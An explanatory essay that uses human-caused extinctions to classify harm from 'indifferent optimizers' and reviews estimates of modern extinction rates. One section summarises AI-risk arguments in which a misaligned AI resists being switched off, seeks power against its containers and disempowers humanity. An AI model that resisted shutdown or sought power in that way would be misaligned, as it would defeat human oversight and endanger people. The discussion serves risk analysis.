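# Harm from Indifferent Optimizers: What Human-Caused Extinctions Suggest About Misaligned AI

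## What is an indifferent optimizer, and how does its harm differ from a natural hazard or an attack?

People have driven many other species extinct, mostly while pursuing food, land or trade and seldom because they wanted those species gone. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers take that history as a warning that machines far more capable than people might likewise harm them as a side effect of pursuing other goals. Judging the comparison requires a term for this kind of harm, since the loss of a species to a housing development is neither a natural hazard nor an attack.

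One well-documented case is the Xerces blue, a butterfly that lived only among coastal sand dunes on the San Francisco Peninsula. Smithsonian Magazine's *This Butterfly Is the First U.S. Insect to Be Wiped Out* reports that decades of livestock grazing and building stripped and bulldozed the dunes, and that a collector took the last specimen at Lobos Creek in 1941. The ranchers and builders wanted the land for pasture and plots. The editors of the journal eLife, assessing *Whole genomes from the extinct Xerces Blue butterfly*, a genetic study of museum specimens, found convincing evidence that its populations had been shrinking and growing more inbred for 75,000 years. This long decline may have made the butterfly easier to wipe out, but it does not explain the loss of the dunes.

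Two tests separate a loss like this from other kinds of harm. The goal test is whether the source of the harm pursues a goal. An earthquake does not, so it is a natural hazard, a source of harm that has no goals and whose frequency people can estimate from past events. The escape test, which applies only to sources with goals, is whether the agent would achieve its goal less well if the victims escaped unharmed. An assassin fails if his victim escapes, so he learns the victim's habits and changes his plan when bodyguards appear. This is a targeted attack, meaning harm by an agent that aims at the victims and adjusts its plan to their defences. The builders in San Francisco would have lost nothing if every Xerces blue had flown to another dune. They acted as an indifferent optimizer, an agent that pursues a goal effectively and gives little or no weight to those its actions harm. Such an agent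 can be a person, a company or a city, and it may know about the damage it does.

### Means, obstacle and side effect

An agent that cares nothing for its victims may still have a use for them. In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) points out that people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, and that hunters wiped out the sea mink although nobody set out to exterminate it. These animals suffered harm as a means, which is harm to victims whose bodies, labour or goods the agent uses. The hunter bore the mink no ill will, but he wanted its skin, so if it got away he had reason to track and outwit it, as an attacker would. The escape test is therefore better at distinguishing kinds of harm than kinds of agent.

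A mosquito control scheme in Florida caused two other kinds of harm at once. Around the Kennedy Space Center, crews diked and flooded the marshes of Merritt Island to remove the moist ground where saltmarsh mosquitoes lay their eggs. By 1989 the flooded areas covered 26,973 acres, according to Environmental History Now's *When Extinction Came to Disney World* (2023). The harm to the mosquitoes was the removal of an obstacle, which is harm to victims whose presence or resistance stands in the way of the agent's goal. The same water covered the nesting grounds of the dusky seaside sparrow, a subspecies of songbird, and its numbers collapsed. The sparrow suffered side-effect harm, which results from pursuing a goal but does nothing to advance it. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service lists further causes, including pollution, pesticides and the draining of other marshes for a highway. By 1979 only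 six of the birds were known to exist, all male.

Philosophers worked out these distinctions to judge actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a grave harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end, but that causing the same harm as a means to that end is wrong. In the stock example, a tactical bomber aims at a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die, while a terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve.

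Intended harms can be divided further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on war, which cites the philosopher Warren Quinn and several later writers, distinguishes opportunistic from eliminative killing. An opportunistic killer uses his victims as a means to something he could not have gained without them, as when an army starves a city to put pressure on its government. An eliminative killer removes his victims as an obstacle because they themselves pose the problem he wants to solve, which is how soldiers mostly kill soldiers.

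The terror bomber is a hard case for the escape test. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, discusses Jonathan Bennett's argument that the bomber needs the civilians only to appear dead until their government surrenders. If they had sat out the raid unharmed in deep shelters and the government never knew, the plan would still have worked. By the escape test, then, the bombing was not an attack on them, which is absurd. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, asks instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that in fact harms them. The terror bomber does, because he intends his bombs to strike the civilians, whatever happens to them afterwards. McMahan found this too broad. If a man asks his uncle to go out in the rain and roll up the car windows, and lightning kills the uncle, at odds of one in a million, then under Quinn's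 definition the request is the same kind of act as the bombing. McMahan would count only intended effects that are themselves harmful, or that the agent believes will cause significant harm or a high probability of it.

A forecaster doesn't need to assign blame, so it is enough to ask whether the agent would have done worse, the same or better if the victims had never been there. If the agent would have done worse, the harm was a means to its goal. A terror bomber over an empty city has nobody to threaten, and a hunter on a coast without minks has no furs to sell. If the agent would have done just as well, the harm was a side effect, as with the tactical bomber and the San Francisco builder. If it would have done better, the victims were an obstacle, as the mosquitoes were for NASA. Obstacles are still hard to classify, because the agent may be content to see them leave. Villagers on land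 that a company wants can save themselves by moving out, without hurting the company, and become its targets only if they stay.

Asking what the agent would have gained or lost also avoids a known bias in judgements about intention. Joshua Knobe showed that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of it, as the encyclopedia's article on double effect describes. Historians who deplore an extinction could make the same error.

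### Why the category matters to a forecaster

Analysts can estimate the risk of a natural hazard by counting past events. If a river has flooded ten times in a century, ten floods is a fair first guess for the next century, because the river does not respond to a new levee by choosing another town. Attackers adapt to defences, so past attacks on a guarded building reveal little about what will happen once the guards leave. An analyst therefore has to model the attacker's strategy, including what he wants, what he can do and where the defences are weak.

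To predict the harm from an indifferent optimizer, it helps to know what it consumes and who depends on the same resources. Someone in 1900 who knew how much of the dunes San Francisco would build over, and that the Xerces blue lived nowhere else, could have predicted the butterfly's extinction even with no record of earlier extinctions. A model of hostile intent would not have helped, because nobody was trying to harm the butterfly.

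A forecast based on counting starts with a reference class, the set of past cases to which the forecaster compares a new case. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. If a valley flooded in ten of the past hundred years, and those hundred years are the reference class, the base rate is one year in ten. Suppose nine of the floods killed 10 people each and the last one killed 910. The average is 100 deaths per flood, although no flood killed close to 100 people, and the last flood accounts for 91 per cent of the deaths. This is a heavy-tailed distribution, one in which a few very large events account for much of the total. A forecaster working just before the last flood would have calculated an average of 10 deaths from the first nine, which is too low by a factor of ten.

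A longer record helps with estimating a heavy tail, but it doesn't correct for choosing the wrong reference class. According to Science News' *This butterfly is the first U.S. insect known to go extinct*, the Xerces blue was the first insect species in the United States whose extinction scientists recognised as caused by people, though they strongly suspect that people also caused the earlier extinction of the Rocky Mountain locust. A forecaster in 1940 who counted recognised cases among American insects would have arrived at a base rate of zero. The informative reference class was species that lived only on land people were about to build on.

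### AI and the comparison with other species

Several writers have compared AI to humanity's dealings with animals, but they did not all have the same kind of harm in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described harm as a means in 2008, when he wrote that an AI could neither hate nor love people and still use their atoms for something else. The physicist Stephen Hawking described harm as a side effect in 2015, imagining the manager of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but floods their anthill. Eden used a similar image a year later, with a motorway in place of the dam. He reported that nearly all serious writers on AI risk dismissed a robot uprising and saw the danger in indifference. He also suggested that a wider gap in intelligence may make the more intelligent party more indifferent, but his examples of pigs and minks only illustrate that claim.

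The philosopher Nick Bostrom emphasized power. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he observed that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. In a talk the following year, he asked why the chimpanzees had not "flicked the off switch to humanity". He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would be much better at this. People who tried to switch such a machine off would be obstacles. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to stay. An AI system that sought power would work against the people containing it. There is a separate dispute about whether a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, would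 behave more like Hawking's engineer or Bostrom's adversary.

The comparison got its current names soon afterwards. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the name "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the researcher Richard Ngo called his version the "second species" argument. He argued that AIs will become better than people at the tasks that let people control the world, and that if the AIs do not want to obey, humanity may become only the second most powerful species on Earth.

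Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set the reasoning out in steps in 2024, in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, where "x-risk" is short for existential risk:

1. Humans dominate other animals, and have even sent some of them extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. When people and animals want the same land, people tend to get it, and the reason is that people are more cognitively capable.
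2. It follows that if a second "species" with greater cognitive abilities arrives, people will no longer control the future, and most of what would have made that future valuable will be lost.
3. AI will be that second "species", because it will overtake people in cognitive ability.

Most objections concern the first step. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Grace and her colleagues list a similar objection, that elephants have not come to dominate moths. They add that human dominance may owe less to individual brains than to culture, the ability to communicate and store what others have learned. Carlsmith similarly observes that a single human without tools or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

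These objections defeat the simple rule that a cleverer species dominates a less clever one. They are weaker against the narrower claim that human intelligence became dangerous to other species when it allowed people, through culture and technology, to remake land on a large scale. Chimpanzees do not clear forests or plough fields, so whatever their advantage over mice, it never led them to take much that mice needed. Carlsmith points out that artificial agents can also form groups and invent technology, and that copying them or passing information between them is much easier than with brains.

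The second step has a gap that the comparison with animals cannot fill. People could lose control over the future without the future losing its value, because an AI that wanted what people want could hold all the power and leave them well off. Grace and her colleagues state no premise about what the AI wants, but Ngo does. In *AGI safety from first principles*, he defends four claims: without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with human ones, and that they will gain control of humanity's future. In his conclusion, he supports the third claim by arguing that human desires are complex and nuanced while the existing tools for shaping the goals of AIs are inadequate. That is a claim about machine learning, so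 butterfly extinctions are not evidence for or against it.

Carlsmith raises the same difficulty and gives it more weight than the case of the mice. Chimpanzees did not intentionally steer the evolution that produced humans, whereas people will control many aspects of the process that produces AI. He leaves open whether that control will be good enough. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

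## Which human-caused extinctions were side effects, and which were intended?

People wiped out the smallpox virus on purpose, but they wiped out dozens of river snail species as a side effect of building dams for electricity. These extinctions suggest different things about how a powerful agent treats others. We can sort individual deaths by asking whether the agent would have fared worse, the same or better without the victims. To classify an extinction, we also have to ask whether anyone gained from the species being gone.

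### Deliberate eradication

In 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against smallpox. Health workers searched for cases village by village, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. The campaign had to stop every infection, because the virus could have spread again from any that remained and countries would have had to go on vaccinating. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Veterinarians pursued rinderpest, a virus that killed cattle, in a similar way, and international agencies declared it eradicated in 2011. In both cases people aimed at the extinction itself and changed their tactics as cases became rarer, so these were targeted attacks.

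The thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, is a less clear case. Tasmanian sheep farmers blamed it for killing their flocks, and from 1888 to 1909 the government paid more than 2,000 bounties, at £1 for each dead adult. The last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo in September 1936, two months after the government legally protected the species. The farmers saw thylacines as an obstacle, but most would presumably have been satisfied if the animals had stayed away from their sheep. The trappers needed the species to survive so they could keep collecting bounties. Biologists also suspect that disease and habitat loss played a part.

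### Killing as a means

Sailors killed the great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, for its meat, oil and feathers. By the 1840s it was so rare that collectors were buying skins, and in 1844 fishermen killed the last known breeding pair on the Icelandic island of Eldey. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* (Szabo, Khwaja and colleagues, 2012) gives 1852 as its best estimate of the extinction date. Hunters in North America killed passenger pigeons for city markets, using the telegraph to learn where flocks were nesting and the railways to ship the meat. Billions were alive in the early 19th century, and the last one died in a Cincinnati zoo in 1914. Steller's sea cow, a giant relative of the manatee, lived around the Commander Islands in the North Pacific. Europeans first described it in 1741, and it was gone by 1768. *Marine conservation palaeobiology* attributes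 its extinction to overhunting.

Scarcity usually protects prey, because a predator that depends on one species starves when that species becomes rare, and the prey recovers. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt explains that this did not restrain people, because they ate many kinds of food and could keep hunting a species that was running out. The sea cow fits his account well. The crews who ate it had come for sea otter furs, so their voyages were still profitable when sea cows became scarce. Scarcity increased the danger to the great auk by raising the price of its skin.

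Each of these killings was harm as a means, but the extinctions were side effects that served nobody and ended the trade. The two classifications help to predict different things. A hunter's aims help to predict which animals he pursues and what he does when they flee. The species' survival depends on whether it breeds faster than all the hunters together kill it, which no hunter needs to have considered.

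### Pure side effects

When people destroy habitat, they kill individuals and eliminate species as a side effect, because nobody wanted anything from either. Farmers and loggers cleared most of the Atlantic Forest in north-eastern Brazil for sugar cane, cattle and timber. Nobody has seen the Alagoas foliage-gleaner, a small brown bird that lived in the remaining patches, since 2011. In Alabama, a power company built a chain of hydroelectric dams on the Coosa River between 1914 and the 1960s. The dams turned fast, shallow water into deep lakes, and more than two dozen species of snail that lived on the river's shoals disappeared. *Marine conservation palaeobiology* gives the marine example of the alga *Vanvoorstia bennettiana*, which land use and pollution drove to extinction.

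The biologists Kristen Saban and John Wiens examined 912 recorded extinctions from the past 500 years and found that three-quarters of those on continents were in freshwater habitats (Butler, 2025, *What a new analysis of extinction data tells us*). Nearly two-thirds of the 912 species lived on islands, however, where the main cause of extinction was different.

### How assessors assign a cause

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, the main world register of threatened and extinct species. Its assessors describe threats with a fixed set of codes, which the Government of British Columbia's *Guidance for threat assessments* (2023) reproduces. The codes for hunting closely follow intention. One covers species that hunters target (harm as a means), another covers species they kill while pursuing something else (side-effect harm), and a third covers persecution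 or control (the removal of an obstacle). A fourth covers cases where the motive is unknown.

Published totals tend not to make these distinctions because they use broader categories. In Conservation Standards' *Direct Threats Classification (V1.0)*, "biological resource use" covers deliberate harvest, accidental harvest and persecution. A total for that category would count the great auk, which was harvested, and the thylacine, which was persecuted, as the same kind of loss.

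Most extinct species faced several threats at once. Szabo and colleagues called a threat primary if they estimated that it had caused most of a bird species' decline, and secondary if it had caused 10 to 49 per cent. For older extinctions, they sometimes inferred the cause from what was harming other species in the same place, or from the order in which threats arrived. They counted primary and secondary threats together, so their percentages add up to more than 100. *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats* instead reports a single primary driver for each species whose status changed, with separate categories for undetermined cases and for the five species with several equal drivers. These shares are easier to add up, but they leave out contributing causes.

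Some causes also work through others. Sodhi et al. (2009) note that clearing habitat can help wipe out a species by giving hunters easier access, or by letting in disease or invasive species (harmful species that people have brought to new places). If a logging road brings in hunters who shoot the last monkeys, the extinction is a side effect of the logging, but the hunters killed the monkeys as a means to an end. No fact about the monkeys determines which of the two an assessor should record.

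Such choices can change the result a great deal. Peh and Bird (2026), in *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction*, recount a dispute in which one pair of researchers linked 2 per cent of extinctions to invasive species, and another pair re-examined the same data and linked 25 per cent. Peh and Bird reviewed the Red List's 981 extinct species, including those that survive only in captivity. They found some link to invasive species for 338, but the link was confirmed or highly likely for only about 206, or 21 per cent. They attribute the 66 per cent with no link to unrelated factors. But they also cite an earlier finding that the cause is known for only about a quarter of extinctions, so that 66 per cent must include many species whose cause of extinction is unknown.

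### How much of the record falls into each category

Invasive species spread mostly as a by-product of travel, trade and settlement, so most of the losses they cause are side effects, as are losses to farming. The table compares these with losses to hunting and harvest, using figures from Szabo and colleagues and from *Insular threat associations within taxa worldwide*, a study of island species.

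| Extinct group | Side effect | Harvest | What the percentages measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species worldwide since 1500 | Invasive species 58.2%, agriculture 14.9% | Hunting 52.4% | Share of species affected; one species can count several times |
| Land vertebrates on islands | Invasive species 43.6%, cultivation 11.6% | Exploitation 34.5% | Share of all recorded links between a species and a threat |
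| Plants on islands | Invasive species 32%, cultivation 24% | Exploitation 14% | Share of all recorded links between a species and a threat |

Invasive species contributed to the extinction of 58.2 per cent of the bird species, so at most 41.8 per cent can have died out through hunting without invasive species. At least 10.6 per cent must have been affected by both. On islands, when each group is weighted by its number of extinct species, side effects make up at least 62 per cent of the recorded threats and harvest makes up between 22 and 28 per cent. These shares are rough because a species with many listed threats counts for more than a species with one.

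Deliberate eradication is harder to count because the totals count persecution as hunting. The few known cases include the thylacine; the Falkland Islands wolf, which sheep farmers poisoned and shot; and the Guadalupe caracara, a Mexican bird of prey that goat herders killed. Even 20 such species would make up only about 2 per cent of the 981 that Peh and Bird examined. Smallpox and rinderpest are not among the 981 because the Red List does not cover viruses.

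Among extinctions with a listed cause, side effects probably contributed to three-fifths or more, harvest to between a fifth and a half, and deliberate eradication to a few per cent at most. The ranges overlap because many species had more than one cause. The estimates are uncertain because most extinctions have no well-established cause and the best-studied ones are of birds and mammals. The balance is different at sea, where the Red List records only 20 species as extinct and hunting accounts for the larger animals among them.

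All these figures classify harvest by what the hunter wanted from each animal. If they instead classified it by what the hunter wanted for the species, extinctions from harvest would also count as side effects, because hardly any hunter wanted the species gone. Side effects would then make up well over 90% of the extinctions with a listed cause. An argument that cites "extinctions people did not intend" therefore relies on a very different number from one that cites "extinctions in which people had no use for the victims."

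### Causes of recent decline

The causes of decline among surviving species rank differently from the causes of past extinctions. In 2019 the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses the state of nature for governments, ranked changes in land and sea use first, followed by direct exploitation, climate change, pollution and invasive species. *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the literature review behind that ranking more fully, so the two are not independent evidence.

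The researchers screened 45,162 studies and kept 163 that compared at least two drivers, so that a driver would not rank higher just because more scientists had studied it. They then compared the drivers head to head and calculated how far each dominated the others. Land and sea use again came first, but its lead over exploitation could easily have been due to chance. Pollution moved up to third. Climate change and invasive species did significantly less damage than the top two. Nearly 30 per cent of the comparisons went against the overall order, and in the oceans exploitation ranked first.

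Invasive species rank near the top among causes of extinction but at the bottom among causes of recent declines. The two rankings cover different periods and places. Most of the studies Jaureguiberry and colleagues used did not consider impacts before 1970, but many island species died out before then. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) reports Saban and Wiens's finding that most species threatened today live on the mainland and face habitat destruction.

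Land-use change harms nearly all the species it affects as a side effect, since it consists mainly of expanding and intensifying farming. Exploitation is a mixture of intended harm and side effects. Jaureguiberry and colleagues count logging and fishing as exploitation, and both harm animals that nobody was trying to harvest, such as birds that nest in felled trees and turtles that drown in nets. They also warn that population data may overrepresent species that people exploit. Both points suggest that the near tie between the top two drivers understates the share of side effects.

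### Is humanity one agent?

Thousands of hunters killed passenger pigeons separately, so it is, strictly speaking, a fiction to describe humanity as an optimizer that wiped out the species. A hunter who spared a nesting site only left more birds for his competitors. In 1857 a committee of the Ohio Senate concluded that the pigeon did not need legal protection. Nobody chose the extinction, and many of the hunters would have been better off without it. Steinhardt lists "coordinated groups of humans" among the drivers of catastrophe and includes overhunting and habitat destruction under that heading, but hunters in a shared market can wipe out a species without a common plan.

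The classification applies to each hunter, farmer and power company separately, so it does not require humanity to be a single agent. It depends only on whether each person or firm pursued a goal while giving little or no weight to the victims. If they all did, their acting independently does not protect the species. "Humanity" is then shorthand for many indifferent optimizers whose effects add up.

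The objection does limit what the record can show about a single agent that controls everything. A sole owner of all the passenger pigeons would have had a reason to stop before the last flock was gone, while competing hunters had none. But the mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that even a sole owner can profit from hunting a slow-breeding animal to extinction, if the money from selling the animals now, once invested, would grow faster than the herd. A single owner would not have saved the snails of the Coosa River, because nobody had a use for them.

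## How much faster are species disappearing because of people, and how certain is the figure?

Some of the extinctions on the Red List would have happened without people. According to Barnosky, Matzke and colleagues (2011), in *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?*, about 99 per cent of the roughly four billion species that have evolved on Earth are gone, and nearly all disappeared before there were people. Biologists therefore compare recent losses with the background extinction rate, the rate at which species disappear without human influence, outside mass extinctions. They often conclude that species are disappearing 100 to 1,000 times as fast because of people. But the same records of birds and mammals can give a multiple of 13 or of more than 1,000, depending mostly on which background rate the researcher chooses.

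### Counting in species-years

Researchers measure extinction rates in extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). One species existing for one year is one species-year. Ten thousand species watched for 500 years make 5 million species-years, so a background rate of 2 E/MSY predicts 10 extinctions among them. A rate of 0.1 E/MSY predicts half an extinction, or one every thousand years.

*Accelerated modern human–induced species losses* (Ceballos, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2015) uses counts from the 2014 Red List, which listed 140 of 10,425 bird species and 77 of 5,513 mammal species as extinct since 1500. Over 514 years, that comes to 26 E/MSY for birds and 27 for mammals. The table compares these losses with what four background rates would predict.

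| Assumed background rate (E/MSY) | Bird extinctions expected since 1500 | Recorded bird extinctions (140) as a multiple | Mammal extinctions expected since 1500 | Recorded mammal extinctions (77) as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.7 | 13 | 5.7 | 14 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 26 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 65 | 1.1 | 68 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 261 | 0.3 | 272 |

Lowering the background rate from 2 to 0.1 raises the multiple twentyfold without a single further extinction.

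The estimate also depends on the period and the definition of "extinct". Since 1900, 35 mammal species have died out, a rate of 56 E/MSY. Ceballos and colleagues made a second count that added species surviving only in captivity and species that assessors believe are gone but have not confirmed extinct. This raises the number of mammal species lost since 1900 to 69 and the rate to 110 E/MSY, which is 55 times a background rate of 2 and about 1,100 times a background rate of 0.1.

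Some published estimates include extinctions that haven't happened yet. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* (2020) calculates a rate 117 times the background rate by assuming, as a thought experiment, that 515 very rare vertebrate species will all be extinct by 2050.

### Where the background rates come from

Fossils are one source for estimating the extinction rate. A palaeontologist can date the oldest and youngest rocks in which a species appears, and the gap between them is roughly how long it lasted. If species last a million years on average, the rate is one extinction per million species-years (1 E/MSY). A rate of 2 means the average species lasts half a million years, and a rate of 0.1 means it lasts ten million.

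The older estimates, between 0.1 and 1 E/MSY, came mainly from marine invertebrates, whose shells fossilise well. Ceballos and colleagues note that these species probably last longer than vertebrate species. Barnosky and colleagues used mammals, which have an exceptionally good fossil record for land animals, and calculated about 1.8 E/MSY. Ceballos and colleagues rounded this up to 2 and applied it to all vertebrates, since birds, reptiles and amphibians lack comparable fossil data. They wanted a high background rate because it makes a human effect harder to demonstrate.

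Even for mammals the estimates differ. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* lists fossil results of 1.8 and 0.4 E/MSY, and another of 0.165 extinctions per million genus-years. It uses such figures to check an estimate of the natural risk to our own species. A genus is a group of closely related species and survives as long as any of them does, so rates for genera tend to understate the rate for species, as Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020) warn in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*.

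The other source is the family tree of living species. Biologists compare DNA to work out when lineages split, then count how many lineages with living descendants existed at each date. If no lineage had ever died out, the logarithm of the count would rise in a straight line. Extinction removes many older branches, while the youngest have had little time to die out, so the line steepens near the present. Biologists estimate the extinction rate from the size of this upturn. The method assumes that species formed and died out at fairly steady rates, and specialists dispute whether trees of living species can separate the two processes at all.

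In 2015, Jurriaan de Vos and colleagues used this method on a large set of family trees and obtained median rates of 0.023 to 0.135 E/MSY. They also looked at how quickly groups of species had grown. They found no sign that diversity was generally declining before people, so they reasoned that species must have gone extinct more slowly than new ones formed. They concluded that the typical background rate was about 0.1 E/MSY, a tenth of the benchmark many researchers had used, and that present rates were about 1,000 times that background rate.

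A present rate of about 100 E/MSY explains the familiar range of 100 to 1,000 times the background rate, since it is 100 times a background rate of 1 and 1,000 times a background rate of 0.1. Stuart Pimm, one of de Vos's co-authors, supported the figure of 100 in a 2014 review in Science. He and his colleagues counted each species from the year scientists first described it, rather than counting every species from 1500. Of 1,230 bird species described after 1900, 13 had died out within about 98,000 species-years, a rate of 132 E/MSY. Counting all birds since 1900 gives a rate of only 48 E/MSY.

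Counting from 1500 treats every species as if people had been observing it since then, so species that died out unnoticed lower the estimated extinction rate. Counting from the date each species was described avoids this but introduces another bias. Scientists described common birds early, so a bird described after 1900 is more likely to be rare and to live in a small area, and its extinction risk is probably higher than the average bird's.

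Plants have yet another background rate. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* cites plant extinction rates of 0.05 to 0.35 E/MSY for the past and 18 to 26 E/MSY for the present, which implies that plants are dying out about 50 to 520 times as fast as they would without people. It also warns that comparisons with fossils need caution because background rates differ so much between groups.

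### Comparing centuries with millions of years

At 1.8 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), about one of the world's 5,570 or so mammal species would go extinct per century. The rate would be zero in most years and about 180 E/MSY in a year when one species disappeared. Rates measured over short intervals therefore vary far more than rates measured over long ones. A century that happens to have unusually many extinctions will look like an acceleration when compared with a million-year average, even if the underlying rate hasn't changed.

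Barnosky and colleagues calculated mammal extinction rates over intervals from 25 million years to one year to test how much the length of the interval affects the result. Over the past thousand years, the highest rate was 24 extinctions per million species-years when they used 1,000-year intervals and 693 when they used one-year intervals. In intervals shorter than a thousand years, the most common rate was zero.

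They then asked how often natural extinctions could have matched those of the last 500 years, in which 80 mammal species died out. A million years contains 2,000 intervals of that length. For the average to stay at 1.8 E/MSY, no more than 126 of them could have been as bad, even if no mammal species died out in the others. If the average was 0.4, the limit falls to 28. Natural losses this large must have been rare, and we already have records of the hunters, ships' rats and dams behind the present ones.

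The mismatch can also make past catastrophes look too mild. Palaeontologists can rarely date extinctions in the rock record to within less than a few hundred thousand years, so a sudden collapse looks like a slow decline. *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?* (Hatfield, Allen and colleagues, 2025) cites a calculation that the estimated extinction rate for the late Triassic, about 201 million years ago, may be 100 times too low if the extinctions took 50,000 years instead of seven million.

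Small islands create a further problem because their species seldom leave fossils. Nearly 30 per cent of land vertebrate species live in places where they have little chance of fossilising, according to research that Hatfield and colleagues cite, and a future palaeontologist working only from fossils would miss 66 to 98 per cent of the present losses. If island species also died out often before people arrived, the background rate estimated from fossils is too low to compare with modern extinctions, most of which are of island species. To address this, Barnosky and colleagues also calculated modern rates without bats, small-island species and species with very small ranges, and still concluded that modern rates were unusually high.

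### Have extinctions slowed since 1900?

Saban and Wiens analyzed 912 extinctions in a paper published in Proceedings of the Royal Society B in October 2025. They found that plants, arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives) and land vertebrates lost species fastest about a hundred years ago, as Stolte reports, and that the rate has fallen since. This contradicted the common claim that extinction is accelerating.

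The evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for a later decline. Climate Science's *Extinction of Species* (2026), a post on a blog sceptical of an extinction crisis, quotes statistical results for the decades from the 1900s to the 2010s. No group showed a significant increase. The decrease was significant for arthropods and plants, but for birds, mammals and all species combined it could have been due to chance.

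*Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) responds to a 2023 study of land vertebrates by Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich, which concluded that the loss of genera was accelerating rapidly and endangered civilisation. Wiens and Saban extended the count to all plants and animals that the Red List covers and found 102 extinct genera out of 22,760, or 0.45 per cent. More than half of the extinct genera were birds or mammals, and 76 per cent lived only on islands. Losses were highest in the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s.

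The two teams disagreed partly because they measured different things. Ceballos and Ehrlich plotted the running total of extinct genera, which can only go up, and compared whole centuries. Wiens and Saban also found more losses in the 20th century than in any earlier one. But the first decade of that century was one of its worst, so losses rose from century to century even though they fell over the decades after 1900.

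Wiens and Saban's test for a decline has its own weakness. They fitted a trend line starting from the peak decades of the 1890s and 1900s, and a line that starts at the highest point of an erratic series will usually slope downwards. Their stronger check adds 37 genera listed as possibly extinct on the Red List. Losses among those genera were fastest in the 1960s, but losses across the combined list still peaked around 1900.

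They suggest three explanations for the slowdown: conservationists have saved some birds and mammals, the most vulnerable genera are already extinct, and assessors have yet to add some recent losses to the list. In a Project Syndicate commentary, Pimm estimated that conservation had cut bird extinctions over recent decades to about 25 E/MSY, from the 100 he would have expected without it. He added that birds are a poor guide to other species because people rush to protect birds.

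Extinctions linked to habitat loss have increased while those linked to overharvesting and invasive species have decreased, according to the environmental news site Mongabay. It also describes an increase in extinctions linked to climate change, though Stolte reports that Saban and Wiens found no such increase in the last 200 years. When the researchers compared past extinctions with the current threat level of 163,000 species, they found that a group's past losses were a poor predictor of its present risk. Extending the falling extinction rate into the future therefore assumes that clearing forests on continents will affect species much as introducing rats to islands did.

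Ehrlich replied in Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?* that counts of extinct species mean little "if you're losing all the insects except a small population of each one". He is concerned with what living things do for people, such as pollinating crops, which a nearly extinct insect no longer does. His argument is a reason to measure abundance as well, but it doesn't support the claim that extinctions are accelerating.

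Robert Cowie, Philippe Bouchet and Benoît Fontaine argued that an earlier article by Wiens and Saban made extinction look rare by dividing known extinctions by all described species, including the great majority that nobody has checked. Among molluscs, about 300 of the roughly 6,000 evaluated species are extinct, or 5 per cent. Tens of thousands of others have not been evaluated, and some of them may also be extinct.

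The study of genera partly avoids this problem because its main figures use only genera with at least one assessed species. If Wiens and Saban had divided by all 209,312 known genera, the extinct share would have fallen from 0.45 to 0.05 per cent. The assessed species may also be a biased sample. Wiens and Saban found 32 insect genera that have living species but whose only species on the Red List is extinct, which suggests that assessors had sought out extinct insects. They calculate that if the sample were unbiased, about 139 more insect genera would have disappeared unnoticed.

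### The last 500 years and the last 66 million

Hatfield and colleagues compared present losses with those since an asteroid struck Earth 66 million years ago and wiped out all dinosaurs except birds. Because rates from such different timescales are hard to compare, they gave weight to the share of genera lost. They started their count about 130,000 years ago, before people had spread across most of the world.

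Of 1,400 mammal genera alive during that period, 1,245 survive in the wild. The 11 per cent loss includes many large mammals that died out in prehistory. Wiens and Saban put the loss of mammal genera since 1500 at 1.6 per cent. One estimate is that 16 per cent of marine genera died out in the late Eocene, before a period of global cooling about 34 million years ago, compared with 8 per cent in ordinary intervals. Hatfield and colleagues caution that the marine figures cover many groups of animals, while the mammal figure covers only one.

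They conclude that the present losses have probably surpassed most others since the asteroid, with the possible exception of those around 34 million years ago. The asteroid wiped out far more, an estimated 40 per cent of genera and 76 per cent of species. The two sides are closer on the size of the losses so far than the public dispute suggests, since neither regards them as comparable to the asteroid's.

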